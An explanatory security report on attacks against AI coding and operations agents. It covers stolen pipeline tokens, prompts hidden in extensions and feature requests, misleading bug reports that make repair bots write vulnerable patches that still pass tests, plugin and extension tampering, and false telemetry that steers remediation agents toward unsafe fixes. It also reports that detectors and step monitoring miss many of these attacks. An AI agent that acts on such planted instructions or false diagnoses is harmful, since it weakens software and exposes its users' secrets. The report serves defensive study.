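On February 28, HackerBot-Claw opened a pull request that altered a setup step in Trivy's repository. A workflow triggered by `pull_request_target` ran the altered step with access to the repository's secrets, including a personal access token. Such a token lets its holder act as a GitHub account, with access that can extend well beyond a single job. Nineteen minutes after the workflow started, the attacker used the token to push a change directly to the repository.

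The attacker then made the repository private, renamed it and put an empty one in its place. They also deleted the releases of versions 0.27.0 to 0.69.1 and published a suspicious version of Trivy's editor extension on Open VSX. Aqua Security removed the vulnerable workflow, withdrew the extension and restored the repository. The company said the incident should not have affected people who had installed Trivy through container images or package managers.

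The extension, which was available for about 34 hours, used AI agents belonging to Trivy's users. According to the blogger Robert, it contained prompts for any AI agent on the user's machine. One version tried to have the agent write a report and upload it to a repository with a particular name. No public repository with that name exists, so there is no visible sign that this part of the attack worked, but the report could have gone to a private repository.

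A second attack on Trivy's users did more harm. A group called TeamPCP altered 76 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action, according to daily.dev's *10 Layers Deep*. Workflows use a version tag to choose which release of an action to run, and whoever controls the action's repository can move the tag to different code. Workflows that used the altered tags therefore ran a program that stole secrets from the runner's memory, even though nobody had changed the workflow files. The software company Elastic reports that the attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines, and says it was possible because stolen tokens were still valid weeks after the theft.

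At both Cline and Trivy, the maintainers knew that an attacker might have their credentials and responded, but left at least one credential working. The attacker at Cline probably got in by hijacking the project's own AI agent, while the attacker at Trivy exploited an ordinary workflow. This difference did not affect what the attackers could do with the tokens.

### The 83 hidden commands

In November 2026, a post by rulestack on the developer site dev.to reported 83 hidden commands in GitHub issues, pull requests and comments, aimed at 61 repositories. The post credits the finding to Radware, the security company where Nakibly and Babo work.

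The targets appear to have been ordinary pipeline scripts rather than AI agents. Rulestack describes the commands as aimed at CI and offers a check for the workflow mistake they exploit. Nakibly and Babo found 30 script injection attempts of this type in their study and excluded them because no AI agent was involved. They were searching for text addressed to AI systems, so they would have found plain shell commands only by accident. That may be why they found 30 and not 83.

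It is not established whether any of the 83 commands ran. The campaign is evidence that attackers still look for script injection in public repositories. It shouldn't count as evidence of attacks on AI agents, although a headline about hidden commands in GitHub issues could give that impression.

### Larger thefts that needed no AI agent

The biggest thefts of pipeline secrets have used stolen accounts. According to Elastic, attackers in the GhostAction campaign of September 2025 compromised 327 GitHub users and added malicious workflow files that stole 3,325 secrets from 817 repositories.

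An attacker can also reach a release through a project's maintainer, as happened in May 2026 during Megalodon, a campaign that infected more than 5,500 repositories. TechRadar's *GitHub hit with another major attack* explains that the attacker put hostile code in the repository of Tiledesk, a software project that publishes on npm. The attacker never touched Tiledesk's npm account. The project's maintainer published the altered code without noticing, in versions released between May 19 and 21.

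The wfx-loot campaign, which began on November 10, 2026, was even larger. Aikido counted 4,837 stolen accounts that opened pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos*. The attacker used these pull requests, which were harmless in themselves, to test whether each account could write to the repository. If it could, the attacker might then add a roughly 1,500-line script to a workflow or to a package's installation process. The script ran and sent out secrets in at least 1,835 repositories, or about 3% of those tested, according to figures in TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos* later reported about 1,970 confirmed cases. Both counts cover only what is publicly visible.

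StepSecurity traced some of the stolen tokens to an app that connects GitHub to the hosting company Fly.io. These tokens let the attacker act as the people who had installed the app. The attacker didn't need to trick an AI agent, and the campaign involved AI only in that the script collected keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI services along with other data.

The attacker also tried to stay unnoticed and keep access. The script's changes often disappeared within a minute, along with the record of the run, so a gap in a workflow's run numbers might be the only trace. In some cloud accounts, the script changed the rules about who may log in. A victim who replaces every stolen password and key, as Cline tried to do, would still have to find and undo those rule changes.

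Attacks through stolen accounts therefore have far more known victims than attacks through hijacked agents. But the wfx-loot attacker could write only where the owner of a stolen account could already write, whereas a bot like Cline's accepts text from anyone with a free GitHub account. Such a bot exposes even a well-guarded project to attackers who haven't stolen an account.

So far, Aikido has found wfx-loot's code in only two published packages. One is a PHP package, and Aikido advises treating any machine that installed or opened it as compromised. The other is a Go module, where the code sits in a workflow file that does nothing when someone builds the software. At least 50 of the people whose accounts were stolen appear to publish packages, so more tampered releases could follow. But Aikido believes the attacker mainly wants pipeline secrets.

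## Bug reports that lead repair bots to write unsafe patches

An outsider may be able to make a project's code less secure without stealing a credential or an account. They report a bug, a repair bot writes a patch (a proposed code change), and the maintainers merge it. The attack succeeds if the patch solves the reported problem and passes the project's tests but weakens the software's security.

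Researchers have shown this attack on copies of real projects, so its evidence grade is "shown in a test system". The closest known attempt by a real attacker is the disguised feature request that Microsoft saw, which probably had no victims.

### From a bug report to a merged patch

Repair bots differ in their details, but most follow a sequence like the one that Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, describe:

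1. Someone files a report, and a filter may check whether it looks hostile or unsuitable for automatic repair.
2. The bot tries to reproduce the fault, often in an isolated environment.
3. It looks for the code responsible, using clues from the report such as error messages and function names.
4. It writes a patch and runs the project's tests.
5. If the tests pass, it opens a pull request, which people or automated reviewers may examine.
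6. A maintainer merges the patch. Some projects merge automatically once the checks pass.

The bug report influences most of these steps, because the bot relies on it to learn what is wrong, where to look and what a fix should achieve. The tests are a more independent check, but they cover only behaviour somebody thought to test. Most confirm that the software does what its users want. A security flaw usually lets an attacker do something extra, which those tests don't cover.

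In an invented example, a web application lets people download files they have uploaded. It rejects any file name with two dots in a row, because two dots can mean "the folder above" and could let people reach the rest of the server. A user correctly reports that they can't download a file called "budget..final.pdf", but falsely adds that the check is obsolete because another part of the system already cleans up file names. The user suggests removing the check.

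The bot reproduces the error, removes the check, and adds a test that downloads the file with the awkward name. The new and old tests all pass because none of them requests a file outside the upload folder, which an attacker can now do. A safe patch would also have passed every test, but it would have checked where the requested file really was and refused anything outside the folder.

### How this differs from prompt injection

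A repair bot has to act on the requests in a bug report, and the request in the example is dangerous only because of a false statement about the rest of the system. A filter that looks for attempts to override the operator's instructions would miss this request because it contains no such attempt.

In *Copilot or Coconspirator*, Khan describes hiding instructions for GitHub's Copilot agent in an ordinary-looking feature request. Once a maintainer assigned the request to Copilot, the agent introduced a flaw into the project's pipeline that Khan could trigger from an outside account. This was prompt injection on a live product. It depended on text that the maintainer couldn't see, whereas a misleading bug report can be visible in full.

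The boundary isn't sharp, though. Many of the reports in the studies below specify the unsafe code for the bot to write, which makes them more like prompt injection than the invented example is.

### The 2025 studies

*When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) and *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* (Peng, Song and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) also tested the idea on SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source Python projects, with tests that show whether a patch fixes each one. The models in all three studies are now old.

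| Study | Agents and models | Reports | Measure of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Przymus and colleagues | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 51 invented reports for five projects | The patch did what the attacker wanted | 46 of 51 (90%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Three agents and five Claude and Gemini models, in 12 combinations | Altered versions of 300 real reports | Share of working patches that contained the planted flaw | 71% to 91% |
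| Peng and colleagues | Three agents and four models, in 12 combinations | Real reports with unsafe advice added | The patch passed all tests and contained the planted flaw | 40.7% for one flaw, with GPT-5 Mini and OpenHands |

The 90% figure includes 13 reports designed only to waste effort, for instance by having the bot add a file of the digits of π. Of the 38 reports meant to weaken the code or attack the build system, 33 succeeded (87%). Fourteen of the 38 were requests to undo the fix for a publicly known vulnerability. One was a complaint that a security check in Django, a web framework, was rejecting legitimate pages and should be removed. The bot restored the vulnerability in 13 of the 14 cases.

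The projects' own tests failed on half of those 14 patches, perhaps because maintainers often add a test when they fix a vulnerability. Across all 51 patches, the tests clearly failed on only 12.

Przymus and colleagues also tested defences before and after the repair. LlamaGuard, a family of models that Meta trained to recognise harmful requests, flagged none of the reports. The best filter, a plain prompt to OpenAI's o4-mini, flagged 24 of the 51 hostile reports and 3 of 100 real issues from one project. If one report in 100 were hostile, this filter would flag about 5 of the 10 hostile reports in every 1,000, along with about 30 ordinary ones, so roughly six out of seven warnings would be false.

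GitHub's scanner CodeQL, which searches code for known kinds of vulnerability without running it, flagged none of the patches. Copilot's automated review commented on security in 30 of them, but only one of those comments was among those it showed most prominently. An experienced developer and a security specialist read the bug reports and thought that people who looked into them would reject most, though they found the requests to undo security fixes harder to recognise.

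Chen and colleagues kept the real bug in each report and added false error messages and requirements. These led the agent to include a flaw that only particular inputs would reach, so the tests didn't trigger it. Their highest figure, 91%, is for an agent running Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. The chance that a report produces a patch that both works and is unsafe is

share of bugs fixed × share of working patches that are unsafe.

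For Gemini 2.0 Flash this is 0.11 × 0.91, or about 10%. For SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 it is 0.45 × 0.87, or about 39%. The more capable model was more useful to the attacker because more of its patches passed the tests.

The researchers managed to trigger the planted flaws in 10% to 73% of the working patches, depending on the agent and model. They tried only a limited set of inputs, so these figures are lower bounds.

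The defences tested gave little protection. A harmful-content detector had an F1 score of zero, meaning it caught none of the attacks. Rewording each report before the agent saw it cut the share of patches that worked but were unsafe from 80% to 76% in one test. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, was right 60% to 71% of the time on evenly mixed cases, where guessing would give 50%.

Peng and colleagues changed the reports less, adding a few lines of advice in the style of a helpful developer and making only one attempt per report. The 40.7% result is for a flaw that exposes private information. According to the project page for *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, the added text recommended logging more data to make debugging easier. Developers often ask for this, and the agents complied with it much more readily than with suggestions to run arbitrary text as code.

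A general instruction to write secure code helped only a little. With the model Kimi K2, it reduced the logging attack's success rate from 54.2% to 43.3%, compared with 0.8% for an unaltered report. In another experiment, the researchers forced all the agent's intermediate steps to match those of a clean run, and the attack still worked 47.5% of the time. Monitoring those steps would therefore miss many of these attacks. The researchers attribute this to contamination of the model's internal state. Put more simply, the report was still in the model's context when it wrote the patch.

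### Newer models and newer reports

Trad, Chen and colleagues published the largest test so far in September 2026, in *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*. For each of 150 SWE-bench tasks, they wrote one hostile bug report for each of five kinds of flaw. They gave the 750 reports to a simple agent running three newer models. They counted an attack as successful only if the patch passed the tests and the planted flaw was connected to the repaired code. GPT-5-Mini produced such a patch for 52.5% of the reports, MiniMax-M2.5 for 54.0% and DeepSeek-R for 48.5%.

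These reports had an advantage because each had already led an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro to add the planted flaw. An attacker could test reports in advance in the same way, using a copy of a public project. When Trad and colleagues tried the older attack by Chen's group on the three newer models, it succeeded only 19% to 26% of the time. They had to reconstruct the text of most of the older reports, which may partly explain the drop.

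They also tested Claude Opus 4.5, but only on the 206 reports that had fooled all three other models. It wrote unsafe but working patches for 85.4% of them. Even if it had resisted all the other reports, its failure rate across the full 750 would have been about 23% (176 reports). The researchers suggest that better coding models may be easier to fool because they follow instructions better, but the test can't establish this, given how they selected the reports.

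The success rates may also overstate the practical danger. The planted code read its input from environment variables, and an attacker who can only file bug reports usually can't set those on the machines where the software runs. Many of these flaws would therefore be hard to exploit without other access.

Scanners missed most of the successful patches. Semgrep flagged 32% to 40% of them and Bandit 10% to 13%. The best detector, Claude Sonnet 4.6 given the report, the patch and the scanners' findings, was right in 75.8% of cases. Judging by the published figures, about four fifths of the cases were hostile, so a detector that rejected everything would have been right slightly more often. Claude was still far more useful, because its scores suggest it caught roughly 70% of the hostile patches and rarely flagged an ordinary one.

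Trad and colleagues examined 600 cases that the combined detectors had missed. In 359, the judging model treated the planted code as part of an ordinary fix or feature. In another 161, it looked for an explicit statement of malicious intent, which an attacker has no reason to include.

### Unsafe patches that nobody asked for

Repair bots also write insecure code when nobody misleads them, so an unsafe patch is weak evidence of an attack. In Peng's study, 4.3% to 6.0% of the working patches for unaltered reports contained a vulnerability, depending on the model. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (2025) confirmed 44 new vulnerabilities introduced by the agent OpenHands but only four by SWE-agent. OpenHands sometimes rewrote much more code than the repair required.

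Some patches only look like security fixes. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one that added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the original call that ran a shell command.

Newer models still often write code that works but isn't secure. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.4 passed the functional tests on 93% of 186 tasks but the security tests on only 28%. The same study presents a promising defence called FALCON, which attacks the changed code before accepting a patch and returns any successful attack to the agent as an example to fix, for up to five rounds. This improved security in every reported combination and mostly preserved the code's function. The extra rounds add to a project's costs, and because the same model wrote and attacked the code, it may miss vulnerabilities that it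 also overlooked when writing.

### What GitHub's Agentic Autofix checks

GitHub sells a repair bot for security alerts called Agentic Autofix. Blanco (2026) reports in *Agentic autofix GitHub* that the company released a public preview in July 2026 and made the product generally available on October 15. According to GitHub's *Agentic autofix for code scanning alerts in public preview* (2026), a developer assigns an alert to Copilot, which explores the code, writes a fix, and reruns CodeQL to check whether the alert is gone. Copilot revises the fix if necessary, then opens a draft pull request for a person to review. GitLab (2026) offers a similar service that tests each fix and gives it a confidence score.

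In November, GitHub's Marcelo Oliveira said in Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix* (2026) that the agent re-runs GitHub's detection engines and the project's own tests. These checks should catch a fix that leaves the alert open, breaks behaviour covered by a test, or adds a flaw the detectors recognise. They can miss a new flaw that neither the detectors nor the tests cover.

GitHub's *About autofix for code scanning*, written during the preview, says the agent checks its work with CodeQL's standard queries, so it can't confirm fixes for alerts from a customer's own queries or the extended security set. The page also says GitHub doesn't guarantee the quality of fixes for alerts from other companies' tools. For the older Copilot Autofix, which suggests a single fix, GitHub's *What is an Application Card?* warns that suggestions may introduce new vulnerabilities and that the system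 doesn't understand the programmer's intent.

Agentic Autofix starts from a scanner's alert, so a stranger can't mislead it just by filing a bug report. Copilot's general coding agent does accept issues. Help Net Security's *GitHub scans the code your pull request never touched* (2026) reports that since October 2025 this agent has scanned its own code with CodeQL and checked for exposed secrets and risky dependencies. Such a scan might catch the patch in the invented example, because access to files outside a permitted folder is a well-known kind of flaw. It would be less likely to catch a patch that removed a rule specific to one application. GitHub now also offers AI scanning for flaws in an application's own logic, but we can't judge how well this works from the 2025 tests of CodeQL.

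On June 18, 2026, the data company Snowflake merged a change to a workflow that created a support ticket for each new GitHub issue. The old version handled the issue's title safely, but the new one pasted it into a shell command, which allowed script injection. According to the security company Wiz, GitHub's security scan examined the final version and didn't flag the flaw. Wiz's AI agent found it five days later and used it to obtain a token that could read Snowflake's internal tickets. Snowflake restored the safe version the same day and found no sign that anyone else had used the token.

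SC Media's *Wiz agent finds Snowflake repo flaw* attributes the change to a commit that Copilot Autofix co-authored. Wiz says it is unclear whether AI helped write the change, so the case is stronger evidence about the scan than about the repair bot.

### Who answers for a bad patch

Oliveira says GitHub is accountable for the quality of the fixes it suggests, and customers are responsible for deciding what to merge. In practice, customers bear most of the responsibility. GitHub describes Agentic Autofix as working on a "best-effort basis", and Oliveira doesn't say what GitHub would owe a customer who merged a harmful fix.

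This division makes sense only if the person who merges the patch has time to examine it. Help Net Security cites a survey of 200 security and technology leaders in which 40% chose the volume of AI-generated code awaiting review as their biggest software security challenge. Oliveira says the previous version of Autofix helped customers fix their backlog of alerts four times as fast as people working alone. That speed also means more patches to review.

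Oliveira advises customers to remove duplicate and invalid alerts, then start with flaws that attackers can reach, and group the fixes so reviewers can keep up. Each fix should come with evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking anything. For a bug report from a stranger, the reviewer also needs to check the reporter's claims. In the invented example, the patch makes exactly the change the reporter requested, and the reviewer would find the problem only by checking whether another part of the system really cleans up the file names.

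## Flaws in the agents' own software and hosting services

An attacker can also target the software around the model instead of the model itself. Developers get agents, extensions and plugins from online marketplaces, and anyone who can alter what a marketplace delivers can run code on its users' machines. Cloud companies host agents and store the agents' keys, so one weak point at a host can expose many customers.

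### Amazon Q's altered release

Amazon Q Developer is AWS's AI coding assistant, available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code). In July 2025, a hacker inserted a prompt into an official release of the extension to make the assistant destroy data.

AWS explains in *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) that its build configuration contained a GitHub token with too much access. The attacker used this token to change the extension's public source code, and AWS's release process automatically included the change in version 1.84.0. The person who took responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had opened a pull request on July 13 and received "admin credentials on a silver platter", according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). The altered version came out on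 July 17.

The attack went through AWS's build pipeline and reached developers' machines, but a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. AWS revoked the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean 1.85.0. The path is still graded "used by real attackers" because the code reached users and only the attacker's mistake made it harmless. The extension had been installed more than 964,000 times, but that total covers its whole history, so the altered version will have reached far fewer people.

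AWS disclosed another flaw in the same assistant in June 2026. If a developer opened a hostile project, the assistant's software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files. SC Media's *Amazon Q Developer extension vulnerability could have exposed cloud credentials* credits Wiz with the discovery and says the commands ran without the user's consent. AWS disputes this in *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), stating that the developer first had to trust the project when prompted. The prompt offers little protection, because a developer who has just downloaded a project to work on it has every reason to accept. AWS fixed the flaw in version 1.65.0 of the underlying component. The flaw affected developers' editors, and there is no public sign that attackers used it.

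### Plugin4Shell and the unchecked version

Coding agents can install plugins, which are packages of extra tools and instructions. A marketplace can "pin" a plugin by recording the hash of the version that a reviewer approved, to stop the plugin's author from changing it after the review. The agent should then install only that version.

The security company AIR found in May 2026 that four major agents requested the pinned version but never checked that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could substitute different code while the pin still looked correct. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell, told the vendors in June and published it in September. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) gives the vendors' responses:

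| Agent | Response by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot (Microsoft) | No fix |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | No fix planned; Google has retired the product and recommends its newer agent, Antigravity |

Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had installed a harmless plugin months earlier, without any action on their part. The code would then run with the same access as the employee using the agent.

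The attack on Claude Code, Codex and Copilot depends on a step that GitHub doesn't allow, so an attacker needed a plugin whose code was on another host. AIR's claim that anyone whose agent installs plugins from a marketplace was exposed is therefore too broad. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* reports that GitHub made this point in its own defence. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Both statements are true, so the Copilot users still without a fix are those who install plugins hosted outside GitHub.

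AIR also calls the attack "proven end to end", based on two earlier projects. In one, AIR's own test plugin spread to more than 26,000 agents before it was removed. In the other, AIR counted 925 skills (packaged instructions for agents) that had been taken from their original maintainers and had reached 134,000 agents. These projects make it plausible that an attacker could take control of a popular plugin. But AIR showed the parts separately, and nobody has reported an attack that combined them, so the grade is "shown on a live product". AIR sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says protected its customers.

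AIR describes the danger mainly for employees' machines. The same flaw should apply to pipeline agents that install plugins, because they would run the same software, though no one has published a demonstration. A temporary runner may also reinstall the plugins for every job. Gemini CLI is the most worrying case because many workflow files on GitHub still referred to its action in September 2026, and any that install plugins will stay exposed until their maintainers switch to another agent.

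Pinning a plugin, even when it works, fixes only the plugin's own code. Red Hat's (2026) advice on Claude Code plugins notes that a plugin may connect the agent to an outside MCP server, whose operator can change what it returns without a commit, a review or a pipeline run. Red Hat also warns against referring to a GitHub action by its main branch, because the code that the branch points to can change, as it did with Trivy's version tags.

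### The false Claude Code update on Cursor's marketplace

Cursor, an AI code editor built on the open-source part of VS Code, has its own extension marketplace. On October 29, 2026, the marketplace delivered altered copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. Cursor says no more than 5,000 users were affected.

The extension looked and worked like the real one. When the editor loaded it, hidden code tried to give the attacker a lasting way to log in to the machine and sent back details such as the user's name, email address and IP address. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) adds that the code sent the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or keys. The attacker could still have used the names to identify which machines held cloud credentials and were worth logging in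 to.

Most of those visits probably couldn't have happened, because turning on remote login requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Windows and Mac computers. The code for Macs also contained a bug. Cursor removed the extension, had the attacker's server taken offline, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. The malicious code left behind separate programs that keep running after the extension is uninstalled, so Cursor advises users to isolate the machine, consider rebuilding it, and replace every credential that it could reach.

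At first it wasn't clear where the altered copy had come from. Researchers at the security company Phorion said they had found it on the Open VSX marketplace. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security disputed this. Microsoft analysed the extension and found no malicious copy on its own marketplace or on npm, and Anthropic confirmed that nobody had breached its systems, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Cursor's later incident report settled the matter in Sharma's favour. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* and TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato* summarise that report, which traces the attack through four steps:

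1. Cursor had given an access key to Fireworks AI, a company that trains and runs AI models for others. The attacker obtained the key from Fireworks.
2. The key opened a store of files that Cursor shared with Fireworks. It held session traces, which are records of coding agents at work, mostly from 2025. Some of them contained credentials that nobody had removed.
3. The attacker used those credentials to enter several of Cursor's internal services, and came away with a credential that could publish to the marketplace.
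4. On October 29, the attacker used this last credential to put the altered extension into the marketplace's cache.

Cursor had noticed the intrusion before the fourth step. It revoked the Fireworks key and replaced the credentials it knew were exposed, but the attacker already had the publishing credential. Cline and Aqua Security had made much the same mistake earlier in the year.

The incident reached developers' machines, but there is no report that it reached a pipeline. A runner doesn't normally open a code editor, although a developer's machine may well hold credentials for a runner. Developers had little chance of spotting the fraud because, as Sharma says, checking the publisher's name doesn't help when the publisher is real.

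### Worms that hide in an assistant's settings

A worm is a program that copies itself from one victim to the next. In 2026, several worms spread through npm packages and used the settings of AI coding assistants to stay in place after victims removed the packages.

These attacks relied on hooks, which are commands that an assistant's software runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session. Configuration-file injection works only if the model follows instructions in a file. A hook runs before the model has seen anything, so using a more resistant model doesn't stop the attack.

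WorkOS's *The npm worm that installs itself into your coding agent* (2026) describes an outbreak that began on August 4, when someone took over the GitHub account behind keyv, a JavaScript library. The attacker released altered versions of the whole family of packages. Installing one ran a program that stole credentials. The worm also committed five files, including settings for Claude Code and VS Code, to every branch it could reach, so that the next person to open the project would run the worm even without installing the package.

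Hive Security counts 323 npm packages in an earlier wave on May 19 and 57 in another on June 3. It warns that deleting the package leaves the altered settings in the project. Tenable's *Your AI agent’s config is now the payload* (2026) says that attackers used to hide their code from AI tools and now run it inside them, which spreads the worm across an organisation's repositories.

Some of this malware did reach pipelines. In a September 8 report, Google's threat researchers said a criminal group they track as UNC6780 had used malware to steal tokens from the memory of GitHub Actions runners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the group used the tokens to publish altered packages that passed automated trust checks. The same malware hid files in the project folders of AI assistants, and the group sold stolen credentials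 for AI tools to other criminals. The grade is therefore "used by real attackers" for pipelines as well as developers' machines, but the thefts from runners didn't depend on an AI agent. TeamPCP's altered Trivy action had stolen secrets from runners' memory in the same way.

The settings files may create a second route into pipelines. The Claude Code Action now restores the `.claude` folder from the base branch, but this wouldn't stop a worm with a maintainer's stolen access, because the worm could write to the base branch itself. No public account describes this happening.

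### Watching an operations agent at work

Customers of a hosted service install nothing and can inspect very little. Microsoft's remediation agent, Azure SRE Agent, had an authentication flaw (CVE-2026-32173) that let outsiders watch its sessions. Microsoft fixed the flaw in the service, so customers had no update to install.

An agent's session is valuable to an eavesdropper. In Microsoft's example of a night-time alert, an eavesdropper would have received the agent's whole diagnosis, while an attacker who had broken into only the monitoring data would have had to work it out. The eavesdropper would also have seen any password that a command printed, so a customer whose agent handled credentials before the flaw was fixed has reason to replace them.

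Review mode and read-only access don't stop an eavesdropper, who doesn't need the agent to change anything. The flaw belongs under "shown on a live product".

The second finding concerns Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, an AWS service where customers run their own agents. One of its tools lets an agent run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside communication. The security company BeyondTrust found that the sandbox still allowed name lookups, the queries that turn a website's name into a network address. These queries can carry small amounts of data, so hostile code could use them to receive commands and send out any data the agent had permission to read.

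BeyondTrust demonstrated this on the live service, but AWS treated it as intended behaviour. AWS clarified its documentation and pointed customers who need full isolation to a mode that runs inside a private network they control. That remedy works for customers who read the documentation, but "sandbox" is a misleading name for a mode that isn't fully isolated, and a customer could reasonably have relied on the name when giving the agent access to private data. An attacker still has to get hostile code into the sandbox, perhaps by prompt injection, so the finding matters most as a weakness in the barrier meant to contain a model that has already been manipulated.

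### Keys stored with hosting companies

Attackers have done far more damage by stealing the keys that hosting companies keep for their customers. By Wiz's count, at least 14 platforms for building and hosting AI applications reported security incidents between October and early November 2026, starting with Fireworks (Infobae, *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial*, 2026). In several cases, the attackers targeted environment variables, where customers store passwords and keys, and looked especially for keys to AI models. Wiz found no flaw common to all the platforms and too little evidence to blame a single group.

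A thief can use a stolen model key, or sell access to it, while the owner pays. Wiz followed two stolen keys. Someone tested each with a single request within 30 minutes of the theft. The first key then received 14 to 120 requests a day, presumably to check that it still worked. Starting on the fourth day, it received about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The second key went unused for a week, and then one address sent about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. The two cases together cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

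Because of the delay, both companies could have avoided almost the entire bill by replacing their keys within three days of the theft. But they had to know about the theft first, which depended on how quickly the platform detected it and told them.

OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, has a Console service that lets a team use OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models without giving each member the keys. This protects the keys from careless colleagues, but it also stores keys for several providers in one place. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* reports that in October an intruder got into an old system OpenCode was about to shut down, and may have taken keys belonging to 1.4% of Console's users. Affected users had to replace the keys everywhere they used them, including in their pipelines.

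### Are these just ordinary flaws?

Nearly all of these flaws, and their remedies, would have been familiar to a security engineer in 2015. AWS gave a token too much access, four agents failed to verify a download, and OpenCode left an old system running. The Amazon Q flaw came a year before Plugin4Shell, which AIR wrongly called the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem. Neither flaw had anything to do with how a language model works.

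Paz's *CursorJacking* describes how the security company LayerX found that any Cursor extension could read the API keys and session tokens that the editor stores on a developer's computer. Cursor replied that this was "the same trust boundary as any other local application", since a malicious program with access to a user's files could read many applications' data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026) lists the problem as unresolved on April 28. Cursor was right about the boundary, but it could still have made the keys harder to read. An extension that changes the editor's colours doesn't need an OpenAI key, and operating systems offer protected storage for such secrets.

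In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) argues for treating an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer, because it inherits its user's privileges, loads material from strangers and acts with little review. The point about privileges is weaker than it seems, because every program a developer runs inherits them. The false Claude Code extension would have done the same harm disguised as a spelling checker, but the Claude Code name gave it a large number of users who would accept the update.

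An agent reads files, runs commands and takes instructions from people in a hurry, and whatever passes through a session can end up in a record of it. Ordinary logs also leak passwords, so the difference is one of degree, but it was large enough to matter at Cursor, where the intruder started with read-only access to old session traces and found working credentials in them. To prevent that step, Cursor would have had to strip the credentials out before sharing the traces, or delete the traces sooner. Patches and better version checks would not have prevented it. According to Cursor, the traces exposed credentials belonging to fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

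## False telemetry that misleads remediation agents

A remediation agent searches telemetry for the cause of a fault, and some of that telemetry repeats what visitors sent to the system. An outsider can therefore get text to the agent without stealing a credential or opening an issue. In this attack, called telemetry injection, the outsider typically supplies a false explanation for a fault and a repair that would make the system less secure.

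Researchers have demonstrated telemetry injection against live products where a person asks an AI agent to investigate logs or errors. Attacks on agents that respond to incidents on their own have so far worked only in test systems.

### How a failed request becomes a log entry

Suppose a visitor asks a web shop for a page that doesn't exist. The server returns an error and writes a log entry to help engineers find the cause. The entry may include the time, the visitor's network address, the name of the missing page, and the page the visitor claims to have come from. The visitor can't put a sentence in the network address but can put one in the page name, because the server logs almost any name the visitor requests. Visitors can also write text into the log through a failed login if the application records the username, because they can type one that doesn't exist.

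Attackers can use errors to insert text into logs because developers deliberately record the input that caused them. Other records can also contain outsiders' text. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that anyone who requests a file from cloud storage chooses the file name in the request, and a provider with accurate logs will record that name word for word. The paper recommends that designers assume attackers have written part of the telemetry.

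Pasquini and colleagues automated the process in a tool called AIOpsDoom. It explores the public parts of a target to find where the application accepts input. It then sends many faulty requests with the attacker's text in different fields, because an outsider can't see which fields the application logs. In one run against a social networking application, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry records containing the text.

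AIOpsDoom leaves the log's format intact, unlike log injection, a long-known attack that breaks the format, for example to forge a separate entry. The application correctly records a request for an oddly named page, so a check for malformed entries finds nothing wrong.

### What starts the agent

The attacker also needs the agent to read the entry. Many agents start when an alert fires, and in the main AIOpsDoom experiment an alert fired after more than 100 web errors in 60 seconds. The attacker's failed requests can therefore do both jobs, since they put the text in the logs and also set off the alert. Most intruders try not to raise an alarm, but this one benefits from it. (An attacker who only wants to run up the victim's bill can use the alert alone.)

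Other agents start when a user files a support ticket or writes in a chat. An attacker who can do either may report that a page is down, which also lets them choose when the agent runs and influence what it looks for. If the agent runs on a fixed schedule, the attacker leaves the errors in the logs and waits for the next run.

### A false diagnosis instead of a command

Pasquini and colleagues wrote injected text that seemed to help the agent finish its task, whereas an ordinary prompt injection openly tells the model to abandon its task for another. Their text gave a plausible cause for the errors, then recommended a repair. In their worked example, it attributed the errors to the web server's outdated encryption support and recommended an upgrade from a software source that the attacker controlled.

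They call this adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system meets its measure of success through a shortcut its designers didn't intend. Here the attacker plants the shortcut. The name is slightly misleading, because nobody is training or rewarding the agent during the attack, but it explains why the method works. The agent has to find a cause and a remedy, and the attacker supplies both.

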